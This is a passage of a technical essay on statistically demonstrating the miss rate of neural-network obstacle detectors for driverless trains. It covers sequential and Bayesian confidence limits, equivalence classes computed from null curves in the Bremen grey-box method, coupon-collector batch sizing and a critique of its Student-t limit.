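With no false negatives, the ratio reaches 1/99 after 2,293 samples, and each false negative raises that number by about 549. If the team checked the ratio after every hundred samples, the published sample counts of 2,300, 2,900 and 3,400 fit zero, one and two false negatives. Five false negatives in the first 300 samples are enough to fail a network. The team ran 48 such tests on six kinds of classifier and four machines, half for accuracy and half for false negatives. Only three of the tests took more than 10,000 samples. One classifier, a network with three hidden layers, passed all of its tests.

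A test with a fixed sample size and the same two risks would need about 10,200 samples and allow 18 false negatives. When the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test needs about 5,000 samples on average, roughly half as many.

The test limits the risk of passing a bad network to 1% only if the network's true error rate is 0.3% or higher, but the published guarantee uses 0.2%. By Wald's approximations, a network with a true rate of 0.2% passes about 31% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.25% passes about 6% of the time. A pass therefore supports only a rate below 0.3% at 99% confidence. This rate is a share of all samples, and the team drew equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, so 0.3% of all samples equals 0.6% of the unsafe ones.

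A sequential test would save less for railway images than these figures suggest. Simulators and solvers labelled the machine states automatically, one at a time, but a team that stages obstacles on a test track has to book the site and actors beforehand and can't easily stop after the 2,293rd image.

### Bayesian limits

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for p. A beta prior with parameters a and b makes updating easy, because after k errors in n images the updated distribution is also beta, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The 95% Bayesian upper limit is the 95th percentile of the updated distribution.

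A uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats all values of p as equally likely. With this prior, 20 errors in 1,000 images give a limit of 2.89%, the same as the exact limit. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½), another common default, gives 2.83%. Both priors are meant to express ignorance about p, but the choice between them matters more when errors are rare. After 1,000 error-free images, the limit is 0.30% with the uniform prior and 0.19% with the Jeffreys prior.

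Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, preferred the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event people care about, such as the next failure. A classical limit does not, and it is based only on the error count. A carefully built network and a careless one get the same limit if both make 20 errors, even though an assessor may have good reasons to trust one more. The classical limit also depends on when the tester planned to stop, whereas the Bayesian result for two errors in 156 images is the same whatever the plan was.

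Classical testers reply that someone has to choose the prior, and that this may be the company that wants approval. They can also point out that planning to stop testing when the results look good leads to more wrong approvals when p is too high, which is what a regulator wants to prevent.

Some Bayesians share the worry about priors. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that nobody can justify a complete distribution for p, and that choosing one for convenience introduces assumptions that can dominate the result when failures are rare. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that p is at most 0.0001". It then finds the prior that gives the least support to the claim among all those consistent with that belief.

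For a test without errors this worst prior is easy to picture. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, ε = 0.0001, so the network is no better than it has to be. It puts the other 10% just above the claimed limit p, because a rate only slightly too high is the hardest to rule out. With prior confidence θ in the goal, the probability that the claim is true after n error-free images is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

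For a claim of p ≤ 0.001, confidence reaches 95% after 830 error-free images if the assessor was already 90% sure that the network meets the goal (θ = 0.9), and after 5,710 if the assessor was only 10% sure. The classical test requires 2,995. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal accidents in self-driving cars. Showing that the cars are as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles without a fatality by the classical method. By their method, it takes 69 million miles if the prior confidence is 90% and 476 million if it is 10%.

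The reduction in required tests therefore comes entirely from the prior. The 90% prior belief needs separate evidence, which Zhao and colleagues would look for in simpler safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, or in the record of similar products. An image classifier has little evidence of either kind. They also point out that with only this partial belief, no number of error-free tests can support a bound below the goal ε.

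The conservative method requires much more testing when errors occur during the test. After 43 fatalities, it requires more than ten times as many miles as the other calculations. To see why, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an image classifier's p lies between 0.1% and 1%, and the network then makes 20 errors in 1,000 images. The exact limit is 2.89%, well below 4%. But the worst prior puts the 90% at 0.1% and the rest just above 4%. Since 20 errors are almost impossible at 0.1%, the support for the claim that p is below 4% drops to practically zero. Nobody who saw an error rate of 2% would believe that p must be either 0.1% or more than 4%. An assessor who expects some errors would therefore have to state more detailed beliefs before the test, including how likely the values in between are.

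Which prior is conservative also depends on the claim. The worst prior for "p is at most 0.001" differs from the worst prior for "the next thousand images will contain no error", and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for the second kind of claim, with or without failures in the test.

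They also warn that small departures from independence can change conservative results considerably. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, address this by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that one failure directly follows another. Their model would suit test images that are frames from a video.

### Very small error probabilities

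Two papers published in 1993 explained why testing cannot establish the failure rates that engineers demand of the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

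Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts from ignorance and sees a program run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run another t hours without failure is one half. Likewise, after 3,000 error-free images, there is an even chance of an error in the next 3,000. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours. With less testing, most of the confidence has to come from prior belief. They add that classical and Bayesian results usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong, so changing methods does not solve the problem.

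Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. Their flight system handles ten inputs a second, so its failure probability per input must be no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a system with the same requirement received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days.

Obstacle detection comes closer to this exception than to the flight system, if the tester counts encounters rather than camera frames. Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable rate of missed obstacles at 10⁻⁷ per hour. With two encounters every 24 hours, a single network without backup could miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a miss. A computer that processes 100 images a second could run the test in seven hours, but collecting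 the obstacles from one train would take about 3,400 years.

The network would almost certainly fail anyway, because the Bremen example assumes that 2% of images are misses, which is thousands of times too many. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore combine several detection channels, so that each channel's error probability can be high enough to demonstrate by testing. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that, for software systems in general, measuring reliability won't always be practical, but where it is, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

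Twenty years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on the lowest failure probability that testing could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They wrote that cheap computers had already lowered it, and that doubt now came more from the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is right. For an image classifier, the oracle is the set of labels. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test that allows no errors on 2.5 million images will include 2,500 wrong labels.

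## Dividing the input space into clusters and equivalence classes

The binomial limit depends only on the number of images and the number of errors. To know which kinds of image the test included, a tester first has to divide the images into kinds.

Testers of ordinary software divide the input space into equivalence classes, which are sets of inputs that a program handles in the same way. If a program applies the brakes at every speed above 120 km/h, a test at 130 km/h can stand in for one at 140 km/h. Testers can find the boundaries between these classes in the source code, but a trained network's code contains no such boundaries. Gleirscher and colleagues note that, until recently, people assumed nobody could calculate equivalence classes for a trained network. Peleska and colleagues calculate them by first sorting images into classification clusters, based on how the network's output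 compares with the true label, and then splitting each cluster into connected pieces, which are the equivalence classes.

### Clusters

Let I be the set of obstacle types in an image, such as {person} or {person, car}. For a clear track it is the empty set, ∅. The network's answer is also a set of types, which gives five kinds of cluster:

| Cluster | True content | Network's answer | What the train does |
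|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "no obstacle" | ∅ | ∅ | Drives on, correctly |
| Correctly detected | I | I | Brakes, correctly |
| Missed | I | ∅ | Drives towards the obstacle |
| False alarm | ∅ | I | Brakes unnecessarily |
| Confused | I | Another set, J | Brakes, for the wrong type |

Only the clusters of missed obstacles are dangerous. Confusing one type of obstacle with another is harmless if the train brakes for every type, but it would matter if the train braked for people and not for birds.

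The Bremen example has 55 combinations of obstacle types, which give 3,136 clusters: 1 for correct "no obstacle" answers, 55 each for detections, misses and false alarms, and 55 × 54 = 2,970 for confusions of one combination with another.

The network outputs "no obstacle" both for images in the cluster of clear tracks and for images in the clusters of missed obstacles, so nobody can tell from the network alone which kind of cluster an image belongs to. Only the true label differs. Although the method uses the network's internals, it therefore needs a label for every image, just as the black-box test does, and a wrong label puts an image in the wrong cluster.

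The group's earlier version had no clusters of misses. Gleirscher and colleagues divide only the images that the network classifies as obstacles, and treat a miss as an obstacle image that fits into none of these classes. Together the classes contain every image that the network classifies as an obstacle, so an obstacle image outside them is one that the network classifies as "no obstacle", and counting such images is the same as counting misses. With the December 2023 version, one can at least check whether the misses themselves fall into different groups.

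### A function that is zero for one answer

The geometric part of the method needs the network's answer as a number. Call the softmax outputs p_1 to p_k, where p_k belongs to "no obstacle" and the others to the obstacle types. The detection function is

Λ = ReLU(p_1 − p_k) + ReLU(p_2 − p_k) + … + ReLU(p_(k−1) − p_k)

If the outputs are 0.11, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.83, every difference is negative, so ReLU turns each one into zero and Λ is 0. If they are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, only the first difference is positive, and Λ equals that difference, 0.2. Λ is zero exactly when no obstacle type has a larger output than "no obstacle".

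Peleska and colleagues define a similar function for each obstacle type j by subtracting p_j from all the outputs. It is zero when type j has the largest output. (In an exact tie between a person and a clear track, both functions are zero, and the decision rule then gives "no obstacle". Such ties are very rare, but a safety engineer would normally resolve them the other way.)

Each function is completely flat across the images that get its answer. A softmax output, by contrast, changes slightly with almost every pixel.

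### Steps that leave the output unchanged

The team also needed a rule for deciding which images in a cluster belong together, which Benfenati and Marta (2022) provide in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*. They treat a network as a chain of smooth functions and measure the distance between inputs by how much the output changes between them.

Riemannian geometry calculates the length of a curve by adding up the lengths of tiny steps, and a metric is the rule that gives each step its length. The method works like this:

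1. Choose a metric for the outputs. For a single output number, the ordinary difference will do.
2. Give each small step between inputs the length of the output change it causes. Mathematicians call this pulling the metric back to the inputs.
3. Look for steps of length zero. A curve made entirely of such steps is a null curve, and the output stays constant along it.
4. Put two inputs in the same class if a null curve connects them.

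The Jacobian J lists how fast each output changes with each input. A small input step v changes the output by about Jv, so the metric gives the step a squared length of vᵀJᵀJv. The metric is singular because some nonzero steps have length zero. With 784 pixels and one output number, steps in at least 783 independent directions have length zero.

A small example network takes two pixels as input, with brightness x and y between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units calculate ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). The score for "obstacle" is twice their sum, which equals 2|x − y|, and the score for "no obstacle" is always 1. The network therefore reports an obstacle when the pixels differ in brightness by more than 0.5.

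At x = 0.9 and y = 0.2, the obstacle score is 1.4. Its slope is 2 with respect to x and −2 with respect to y, so a step (a, b) has length 2|a − b|. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 is a step of length zero and leaves the score at 1.4. Brightening x by 0.1 and darkening y by 0.1 is a step of length 0.4 and raises the score to 1.8. The null curve through this point is the straight line from (0.7, 0) to (1, 0.3), along which x exceeds y by 0.7.

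In larger networks the null curves can bend. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) finds the null directions as the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with eigenvalue zero (here, the direction (1, 1)). It then traces the class by solving a differential equation whose solution always moves in a null direction. In one of its examples, a shallow network with three inputs, the classes are curves.

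If the output is the score itself, this definition gives infinitely many classes, which no test could cover. In the two-pixel network, the line through (0.9, 0.2) is one class, and each line parallel to it is another. The point (0.8, 0.2) has a score of 1.2 and so belongs to a different class from (0.9, 0.2), although the network reports an obstacle at both points.

The detection function solves this problem because it is flat. For the answer "obstacle", it is zero wherever the obstacle score is at least 1, so every step inside that region has length zero. The region consists of two triangles, one where x is much brighter than y and one where y is much brighter than x. Any path between them must cross the band where the pixels have similar brightness, and there the function rises above zero, reaching 0.46 where they are equal. The answer "obstacle" therefore has two classes, and "no obstacle"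 has one.

Gleirscher and colleagues also say that, for a real network, some pairs of obstacle images are connected only by paths that pass through "no obstacle" images.

### From curves to straight lines

The original theory requires smooth functions, but ReLU (at zero) and max pooling have corners. A smooth function such as softplus, ln(1 + e^(kx))/k, can replace ReLU and approximates it more closely as k grows. However, softplus is always positive and always increasing, so using it in the detection function would tilt the flat regions slightly and could split them into infinitely many classes again.

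Brüning, Höfer, Huang and Peleska showed how to work with the real layers instead, using ordinary calculus in place of manifolds and metrics. The chain rule gives the network's Jacobian as the product of its layers' Jacobians, and a null curve is a curve that always moves in a direction where the calculated change in output is zero. They intended their paper for *Engineering Safe and Trustworthy Cyber Physical Systems* (2026), a collection of essays dedicated to Werner Damm, and Part II of the Bremen report reuses much of the paper's text.

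The team sets the slope of ReLU to zero at its corner. This can give a wrong slope at a single point. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the rule gives 0 at x = 0. An appendix to the report proves that this does no harm, because the detection function is constant along any piecewise smooth curve where the calculated change is zero at every point. The proof extends to max pooling because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). A completely black or white pixel can change in only one direction, so the team uses one-sided slopes there.

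The detection function is flat, so any straight line that stays inside a region where the function is zero is a null curve. This allows the most useful simplification, in which Peleska and colleagues redefine a class as all the images connected to a given image by a chain of straight null segments. They call this an acceptable approximation of the original class, since a chain of short segments can follow any curve closely.

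Two images belong to the same equivalence class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's predicted label. This definition keeps very little of the geometry. A program can check it by looking at the predicted labels along the way, without a metric or a Jacobian.

The check can also be exact. Along a straight line between two images, each score before softmax changes at a constant rate until a ReLU unit switches on or off or a max-pooling block selects a different pixel. Softmax doesn't change which score is largest, so if the same label has the largest score at both ends and at every switching point, it has the largest score everywhere in between. Checking a fixed number of points, say 100, would be simpler but could miss a narrow region with a different label.

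### Algorithm 1

Algorithm 1 sorts the training and validation images into classes. It builds a map, τ, from each image to a representative of its class, which is the image that started the class. In outline:

1. Take the next image and find its cluster from its label and the network's answer.
2. Go through the images already sorted in that cluster, and check whether a straight null segment connects the new image to one of them. The flag that marks the answer as correct or wrong must also stay the same along the segment.
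3. If the check succeeds for an earlier image u, put the new image v in the same class by setting τ(v) = τ(u).
4. If it fails for all of them, start a new class by setting τ(v) = v.

The number of classes is the number of different representatives. Algorithm 2 does the same for each new image during the test campaign, so the testers don't have to know all the classes before testing begins. If it returns τ(v) = v, then v belongs to a new class, and the testers have to revise the class probabilities.

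The classes that Algorithm 1 finds can depend on the order of the images. For example, suppose another two-pixel network reports an obstacle when either pixel is brighter than 0.6, and the images are A = (0.9, 0.1), B = (0.1, 0.9) and C = (0.9, 0.9). The straight line from A to B passes through (0.5, 0.5), where the network reports no obstacle, but the lines from A to C and from C to B stay inside the obstacle region. Algorithm 1 finds one class if the images arrive in the order A, C, B. If they arrive in the order A, B, C, it starts a second class for B before C arrives and doesn't merge the two afterwards.

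Peleska and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it rarely happened in their experiments. They also argue that extra classes are harmless because such classes only make the test larger and don't change the estimated error probability. This is right for the count of errors, but the campaign also uses the rate at which new classes appear, and that rate would include classes that exist only because two images arrived in the wrong order.

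A successful check proves that two images are connected, but a failed check does not prove that they are separate, because a path with a bend may still connect them. If the checks are exact and the labels are right, the number of classes found is therefore an upper limit on the number of separate pieces that contain the sorted images. The whole input space may have more pieces, since some may contain none of the images.

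The number of classes found also depends on how the images encode brightness. If the camera software brightened the mid-tones, the regions would stretch, but no piece would split or join another. Straight lines between images would then pass through different intermediate images, so Algorithm 1 could find a different number of classes even though the network is effectively the same.

### The experiment with digits

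The team tested the method on their small MNIST network, which they had trained for 50 passes through the data to an accuracy of 98.99%. They rebuilt the network in Mathematica to calculate the slopes and wrote about 950 lines of Python for the two algorithms. They processed each cluster on one core of a server processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Digits | Training images | Classes found | Errors | Running time | Time per image |
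|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,923 | 1 | None | 371 s | 0.06 s |
| 1 | 6,742 | 2 | 1 miss | 1,998 s | 0.30 s |
| 2 | 5,958 | 1 | 5 misses, 1 wrong type | 1,752 s | 0.29 s |
| 3 to 9 ("no obstacle") | 41,377 | 1 | 5 false alarms | 12,203 s | 0.29 s |

Algorithm 1 found five classes. All 41,372 correctly classified "no obstacle" images are in one class, although they show seven different digits. The digit 1 has two classes. These may be separate regions of the input space, or the second may exist only because of the order of the images. The team could check this by shuffling the images and rerunning the program.

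The running times support the claim that order matters little for this network. The "no obstacle" cluster is about seven times as large as the cluster for the digit 2, but the time per image is the same. If the program had often needed to search through a large share of the earlier images, the larger cluster would have taken longer per image. So most images must have connected to one of the first few the program tried. Images of the digit 0 seem to have connected even sooner, which is also how Peleska and colleagues explain that cluster's short running time.

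These five classes leave out the errors. In the table, a cluster is the set of all images of one digit or group of digits, so the misclassified images are exceptions within it. Under the definitions in Part III of the report, the 12 errors belong in clusters separate from the correctly classified images. The single miss of a 1 and the single confusion must each form a class. The five misses of a 2 could form one to five classes, as could the five false alarms, so the true total is between 9 and 17.

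The omission matters because the statistical test mainly concerns the classes of missed obstacles. In the railway example, the team assumes three classes for each cluster of misses or false alarms and cites the digit experiment as support. But that experiment counted one or two classes per cluster of correct answers and did not count classes for errors. With only six misses among 60,000 training images, it could hardly have shown how misses group together.

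Algorithm 2 stopped early, after 21 seconds, when it had sorted 327 of the 10,000 test images. It found two images with the wrong obstacle type and one miss. A run without the early stop found 52 misses in the whole test set. Only 3,147 of the test images show a 0, 1 or 2, so the network missed 1.7% of the "obstacles".

At 0.065 seconds per image, sorting the 450,000 images of the grey-box campaign would take about eight hours on one core, which is short compared with the time needed to collect and label them. Sorting takes longer if there are many classes, because the program has to compare an image with every earlier image in its cluster before starting a new class. With 40,000 earlier images, starting one new class would take about 40 minutes. In the worst case, where none of the 41,377 "no obstacle" images connects to any other, the program would need 856 million comparisons. At 0.06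 seconds each, these would take more than a year and a half.

The experiment shows that the algorithms run and find a small number of classes in a small network. Peleska and colleagues conclude that it shows the network is suitable for integration into the obstacle detection of a driverless freight train, but it can't show that because the network recognises only handwritten digits.

### Thresholds and labels

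The classes depend on the rule that turns the outputs into an answer. Instead of going by the largest output, a cautious engineer might stop the train whenever the "no obstacle" output is below 0.9. This would enlarge the obstacle region, and separate pieces of it could merge. The "no obstacle" region would shrink and could split. The tester would then have to sort the images again, even though the network's weights had not changed.

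Obtaining the true labels is a more serious difficulty. Peleska and colleagues require the correct/error flag to stay the same along the whole segment, so every image on it needs a true label. These images are blends of the two endpoints. Halfway between a photograph of a person on the left rail and one of a person on the right, both people are half transparent. An equal blend of a 6 and a 9 may look like an 8, or like no digit at all. Nobody has labelled these images, and many have no correct label.

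The first two-pixel network shows how this can change the result. The network reports an obstacle only when the pixels differ by more than 0.5. If there is an obstacle whenever they differ by more than 0.4, the network misses the obstacles in two narrow strips, one on each side of the band. The points (0.6, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.6) are both misses. The straight line between them passes through (0.375, 0.375), where the track is clear and the network's answer is correct. The network answers "no obstacle" along the whole line, but the flag in the middle differs from the flag at both ends.

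The program puts the two misses in one class if it checks the flag only at the ends of the line, but it would put them in separate classes if it had true labels for the whole line. Checking just 20 blended images for each of the 60,000 training images would require 1.2 million extra labels, so in practice a tester can check only the ends. The classes of missed obstacles then depend on where the network outputs "no obstacle" and on the labels of the collected images, and these classes may contain correctly classified images.

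The report notes that if one member of a class is misclassified, all the others are too. This is true by definition, since the flag is part of what defines the class, so a tester can't use it to infer anything about an unlabelled image. Suppose a new image connects by a null segment both to a known clear track and to a known miss. The network gives all three the same output, so only a person who looks at the new image can tell which of the two classes it belongs to.

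For the same reason, the members of a class have less in common than they would in ordinary software, where the inputs in a class usually follow the same path through the code. Images in the same class get the same answer and are connected through other images with that answer, but they may activate very different neurons.

### Larger networks and several obstacles

Peleska and colleagues discuss two threats to the validity of their experiment. One is that softmax suits images with at most one obstacle, but a level crossing may contain several, such as a motorcycle in front of a truck. They propose replacing softmax with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which turns each score v into a separate value between 0 and 1. An obstacle type counts as present if its value is at least 0.5, which is exactly when ReLU(0.5 − value) is zero. The mathematics still applies because it again involves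 only smooth functions and ReLU.

However, the sigmoid allows contradictory answers. All the values may be below 0.5, or the values for "person" and "no obstacle" may both be above it. The authors treat such results as a sign of uncertainty, but the five kinds of cluster require one definite answer for every image. A tester would need an extra rule, such as treating every contradictory result as "obstacle".

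The size of real images could also make the method too slow. The authors expect it to remain fast enough because it was fast on the digits, and they describe colour, which replaces one grey value per pixel with three, as the only real increase in mathematical complexity. But resolution adds much more than colour does. A colour image of 1920 × 1080 pixels has 6.2 million input values, almost 8,000 times as many as an MNIST digit, and the images cannot be shrunk much if a train has to detect people several hundred metres away. The network would also have far more ReLU units, and the answer along a segment might change at each of them.

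The number of classes could also grow, but the team tested only one small network, so they couldn't measure how fast. The report still concludes that the method "scales well". The team next planned to run an evaluation with colour images of real obstacles and to search for brittleness, where a tiny change in an image changes the answer.

The geometric theory has since moved in the same direction as the Bremen simplification. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) extends the theory to piecewise differentiable layers and uses random walks to explore classes with more than one dimension. A walk that moves only in null directions produces a series of inputs with the same output, so a tester could use it to find other inputs in the same class as a known miss. A person would still have to inspect those inputs to decide which contain an obstacle.

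## Running a test campaign that covers every class

Once a program has sorted the training images into equivalence classes, the tester can plan the campaign. Unlike an ordinary binomial test, the Bremen grey-box test requires every batch of test images to cover every known class, and the tester calculates the upper confidence limit from the differences between batches, not from the total number of errors.

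### The procedure

Peleska and colleagues describe a campaign with these steps:

1. Count the classes that Algorithm 1 found in the training and validation images.
2. Estimate the probability of each class as its share of those images.
3. Choose a batch size q so that a random batch will probably hit every class.
4. Draw w batches of q labelled images at random, run the network on them, and sort each image into its class with Algorithm 2.
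5. Count the misses and the false alarms in each batch.
6. If a batch fails to hit a known class, increase q, redistribute the images already tested over larger batches, and count again.
7. If an image belongs to a class that nobody has seen before, add the class to the list and extend the test.
8. Calculate the average miss rate over the batches and its upper confidence limit.

The team wants a confidence limit only for misses. They accept the average for false alarms because underestimating them leads to delays rather than collisions.

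The probabilities in step 2 are only starting values, but bad ones can waste a lot of testing. In the digit experiment, misses were about fifty times as common in the test images as in the training images. A tester who estimated the probabilities of the missed-obstacle classes from those training images would put them too low by that factor on average, and would plan batches too large by the same factor. Using only validation images avoids this, but there are usually fewer of them, and the estimated probability of a class that appears only once or twice is very uncertain.

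### How many images it takes to hit every class

Choosing q is a version of the coupon collector's problem. A collector buys packets that each contain one random card and wants to know how many packets it takes to complete the set. Here the packets are test images and the cards are equivalence classes.

If m classes all have the same probability p, the average is easy to work out. While r classes are still missing, the next image hits one of them with probability rp, so the next new class takes 1/(rp) images on average. Adding up these waits, from r = m down to r = 1, gives the expected number of draws:

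E(X) = (1/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

With unequal probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the waits depend on which classes are still missing, and the sum becomes unmanageable. The usual way out is to replace the count of images with a clock. Imagine that images arrive at random moments, one per second on average. Images of class i then arrive at an average rate of p_i per second, and the arrivals in different classes are independent of one another. (They aren't independent if the number of images is fixed, because an image that falls into one class cannot fall into another.) The calculation then takes four short steps:

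- Class i has appeared by time x with probability 1 − e^(−p_i x).
- All classes have appeared by time x with probability ∏(1 − e^(−p_i x)), the product over all classes.
- At least one class is still missing with probability 1 − ∏(1 − e^(−p_i x)).
- The average time until the set is complete is the integral of that last probability over all x.

Since one image arrives per second on average, the expected number of images equals the expected number of seconds:

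E(X) = ∫ [1 − ∏(1 − e^(−p_i x))] dx, with x running from 0 to infinity

For two classes the integral is 1/p_1 + 1/p_2 − 1/(p_1 + p_2). If each class has a probability of one half, this gives 3 images, because the first image always covers a new class and the other class takes two more on average. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 10.1 images, nearly all of them drawn while waiting for the rarer class.

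An average is not enough to plan a batch, because many batches of average size will be incomplete. The tester needs the probability that k images leave at least one class unhit. Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, use the exact formula to test ordinary programs whose output varies from run to run. It adds the probabilities of missing each single class, subtracts those of missing each pair, adds those for each group of three, and so on:

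P(X > k) = Σ(1 − p_i)^k − Σ(1 − p_i − p_j)^k + …

Their "classes" are just two, a run in which the program passes a check and one in which it fails. If failures have a probability of 1%, 390 runs will include one with a probability of at least 98%. With hundreds of unequal classes the full formula has far too many terms, but the first sum is always an upper limit on the answer. For m equally likely classes and an accepted risk δ of an incomplete batch, it leads to a simple rule:

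q ≈ (1/p) × ln(m/δ)

Christensen and colleagues also consider a tester who assumes too low a probability. The planned number of runs is then too high, but this does little harm because their test stops at the first failure. A Bremen batch does not stop once every class has appeared, so someone has to collect and label every surplus image. Assuming too high a probability is worse for coverage. If a class has a probability of 1 in 8,250, about 2 in 100,000 batches of 90,000 images will contain no image of it. If the true probability is half that, about 430 will.

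In an earlier form of the method, Gleirscher and colleagues did not use fixed batches. They drew images until every class had appeared, repeated this many times, and chose a run length that was nearly always enough to cover every class. This requires no estimate of the class probabilities, but in the railway example below, a hundred such runs would use more than five million images. Calculating or simulating the run length from estimated probabilities instead takes a few seconds.

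### The railway example

In the Bremen team's invented case, each of the 55 combinations of obstacle types has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, 165 of each in total. Misses and false alarms each make up 2% of all images, spread evenly, so each of the 330 classes has a probability of 0.02/165, or 1 in 8,250. Peleska and colleagues treat the recognised clear tracks and the detected obstacles, with 48% each, as one class apiece, which brings the number of classes to 332. (No probability is left for confusions between obstacle types, although these account for most of the clusters.)

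The correct answers hardly affect the calculation, because both kinds will almost certainly appear within the first twenty images. Anceaume, Busnel and Sericola (2014), in *New results on a generalized coupon collector problem using Markov chains*, cover this situation with a "null coupon", a draw that adds nothing to the collection. With m equally likely classes and a probability p_0 of drawing a null coupon, the expected number of draws is

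E(X) = m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / (1 − p_0) = 330 × 6.378 / 0.04 = 52,617

Peleska and colleagues got the same figure from the integral. On average, the first of the 330 classes takes 25 images to cover and the last takes 8,250. The last ten together take about 24,000, almost half the total.

The number of draws also varies a lot between attempts, with a standard deviation of about 10,600 in this case. *The mean and variance in coupons required to complete a collection* (2020) covers both the mean and the variance, for equal and unequal probabilities. The next table gives the risk for several batch sizes.

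| Batch size | Chance that a batch is incomplete | Chance that at least one of five is |
|---|---|---|
| 52,617 | 43% | 94% |
| 70,000 | 6.6% | 29% |
| 85,800 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 90,000 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 99,100 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The expected value is therefore a poor choice for q, even as a starting point. Peleska and colleagues suggest starting with it but then switch to 90,000, which was "always sufficient" in their simulations. This agrees with the calculation, in which a batch needs 85,800 images for a 99% chance of covering every class, and each of the five batches needs 99,100 for a 99% chance that they all do.

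The number of classes matters much less than their probabilities. Dropping the 165 false-alarm classes, which don't affect the safety limit, would reduce the 99% batch only from 85,800 to about 80,100, because q grows with the logarithm of m. But if Algorithm 1 split every class in two without changing the overall error rates, each class would be half as likely and the batch would grow to 183,000. Peleska and colleagues accept superfluous classes to keep the algorithm simple, which could require an increase of this size.

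The example assumes that the 330 classes that together make up 4% of images are equally common, which is the best case. Anceaume and colleagues prove that, for a given p_0, equal probabilities minimise both the expected number of draws needed to cover every class and the chance that any given number of draws will be too few. Making one class ten times rarer raises the expected number from 52,617 to about 96,500, and the batch size needed for a 99% chance of covering every class to 380,000. If the second most common class were half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on, such a batch would need about 430,000 images, and five batches more than two million. Real obstacle classes are unlikely to be equally common, since people on the track are presumably more common than a boulder next to a cow.

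### A limit from five batches

The tester now has w miss rates, one per batch. Their average is p̄, and s is their standard deviation:

s = √(Σ(rate − p̄)² / (w − 1))

The upper confidence limit is

UCL = p̄ + t(α, w−1) × s/√w

Here s/√w is the standard error of the average. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom and accounts for s being an estimate. For α = 0.001 and very many batches, t is close to 3.09, as in the normal formula. With five batches it is 7.17, because five rates can easily be close together by chance, which makes s too small.

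Student's formula requires the batch rates to be normally distributed. The formula works here because each rate is an average over 90,000 results, which makes it close to normal at an error rate of 2%. Peleska and colleagues instead appeal to the central limit theorem "for sufficiently large numbers" of batches, but five batches are too few for that argument.

In their simulated campaign, p̄ was 0.020 and s was 0.00025, which gives

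0.020 + 7.173 × 0.00025/√5 = 0.0208

The paper gives 0.0209. The difference is probably due to rounding, if the average was slightly above 0.020. The paper concludes that five batches, or 450,000 images, are enough because the margin above the average is on the order of 0.001.

However, the simulated value of s was low by luck. If the images are independent, the miss rate of a batch has a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98/90,000) = 0.00047, nearly twice the simulated 0.00025. A value that low occurs in about 11% of campaigns with five such batches. The value for false alarms, 0.00028, was also low, and both would be this low only about one time in fifty. The team presents these numbers as examples of what the simulation yields and doesn't say how many runs it made. With s at 0.00047, the margin is 0.0015 and the limit is 2.15%. Only about 22% of five-batch campaigns would have a margin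 of 0.001 or less.

To reach a margin of 0.001, the tester should plan for seven batches of 85,800 images, or about 600,000 in total. Seven batches give a margin of 0.00094, while six leave it above 0.0011.

### What the batches cost

For the same margin, a plain binomial test needs about 187,000 images by the normal approximation, or 195,000 by the exact formula. If the images are independent, batching triples the size of the test without adding information about p.

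The batch method and the binomial calculation estimate the same standard error. The batch method uses s/√w. The true variance of a batch rate is p(1 − p)/q, so s²/w estimates p(1 − p)/(wq). Since wq is the total number of images, n, this equals p(1 − p)/n, which is the variance the binomial calculation uses. With 9,000 misses in 450,000 images, the binomial standard error from the pooled count is accurate to about half a per cent, while s from five batches is typically off by about a third. The batch method needs a large value of t to allow for the error in s.

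| Method, at an observed miss rate of 2% and α = 0.001 | Images | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial limit | 195,000 | 0.10 |
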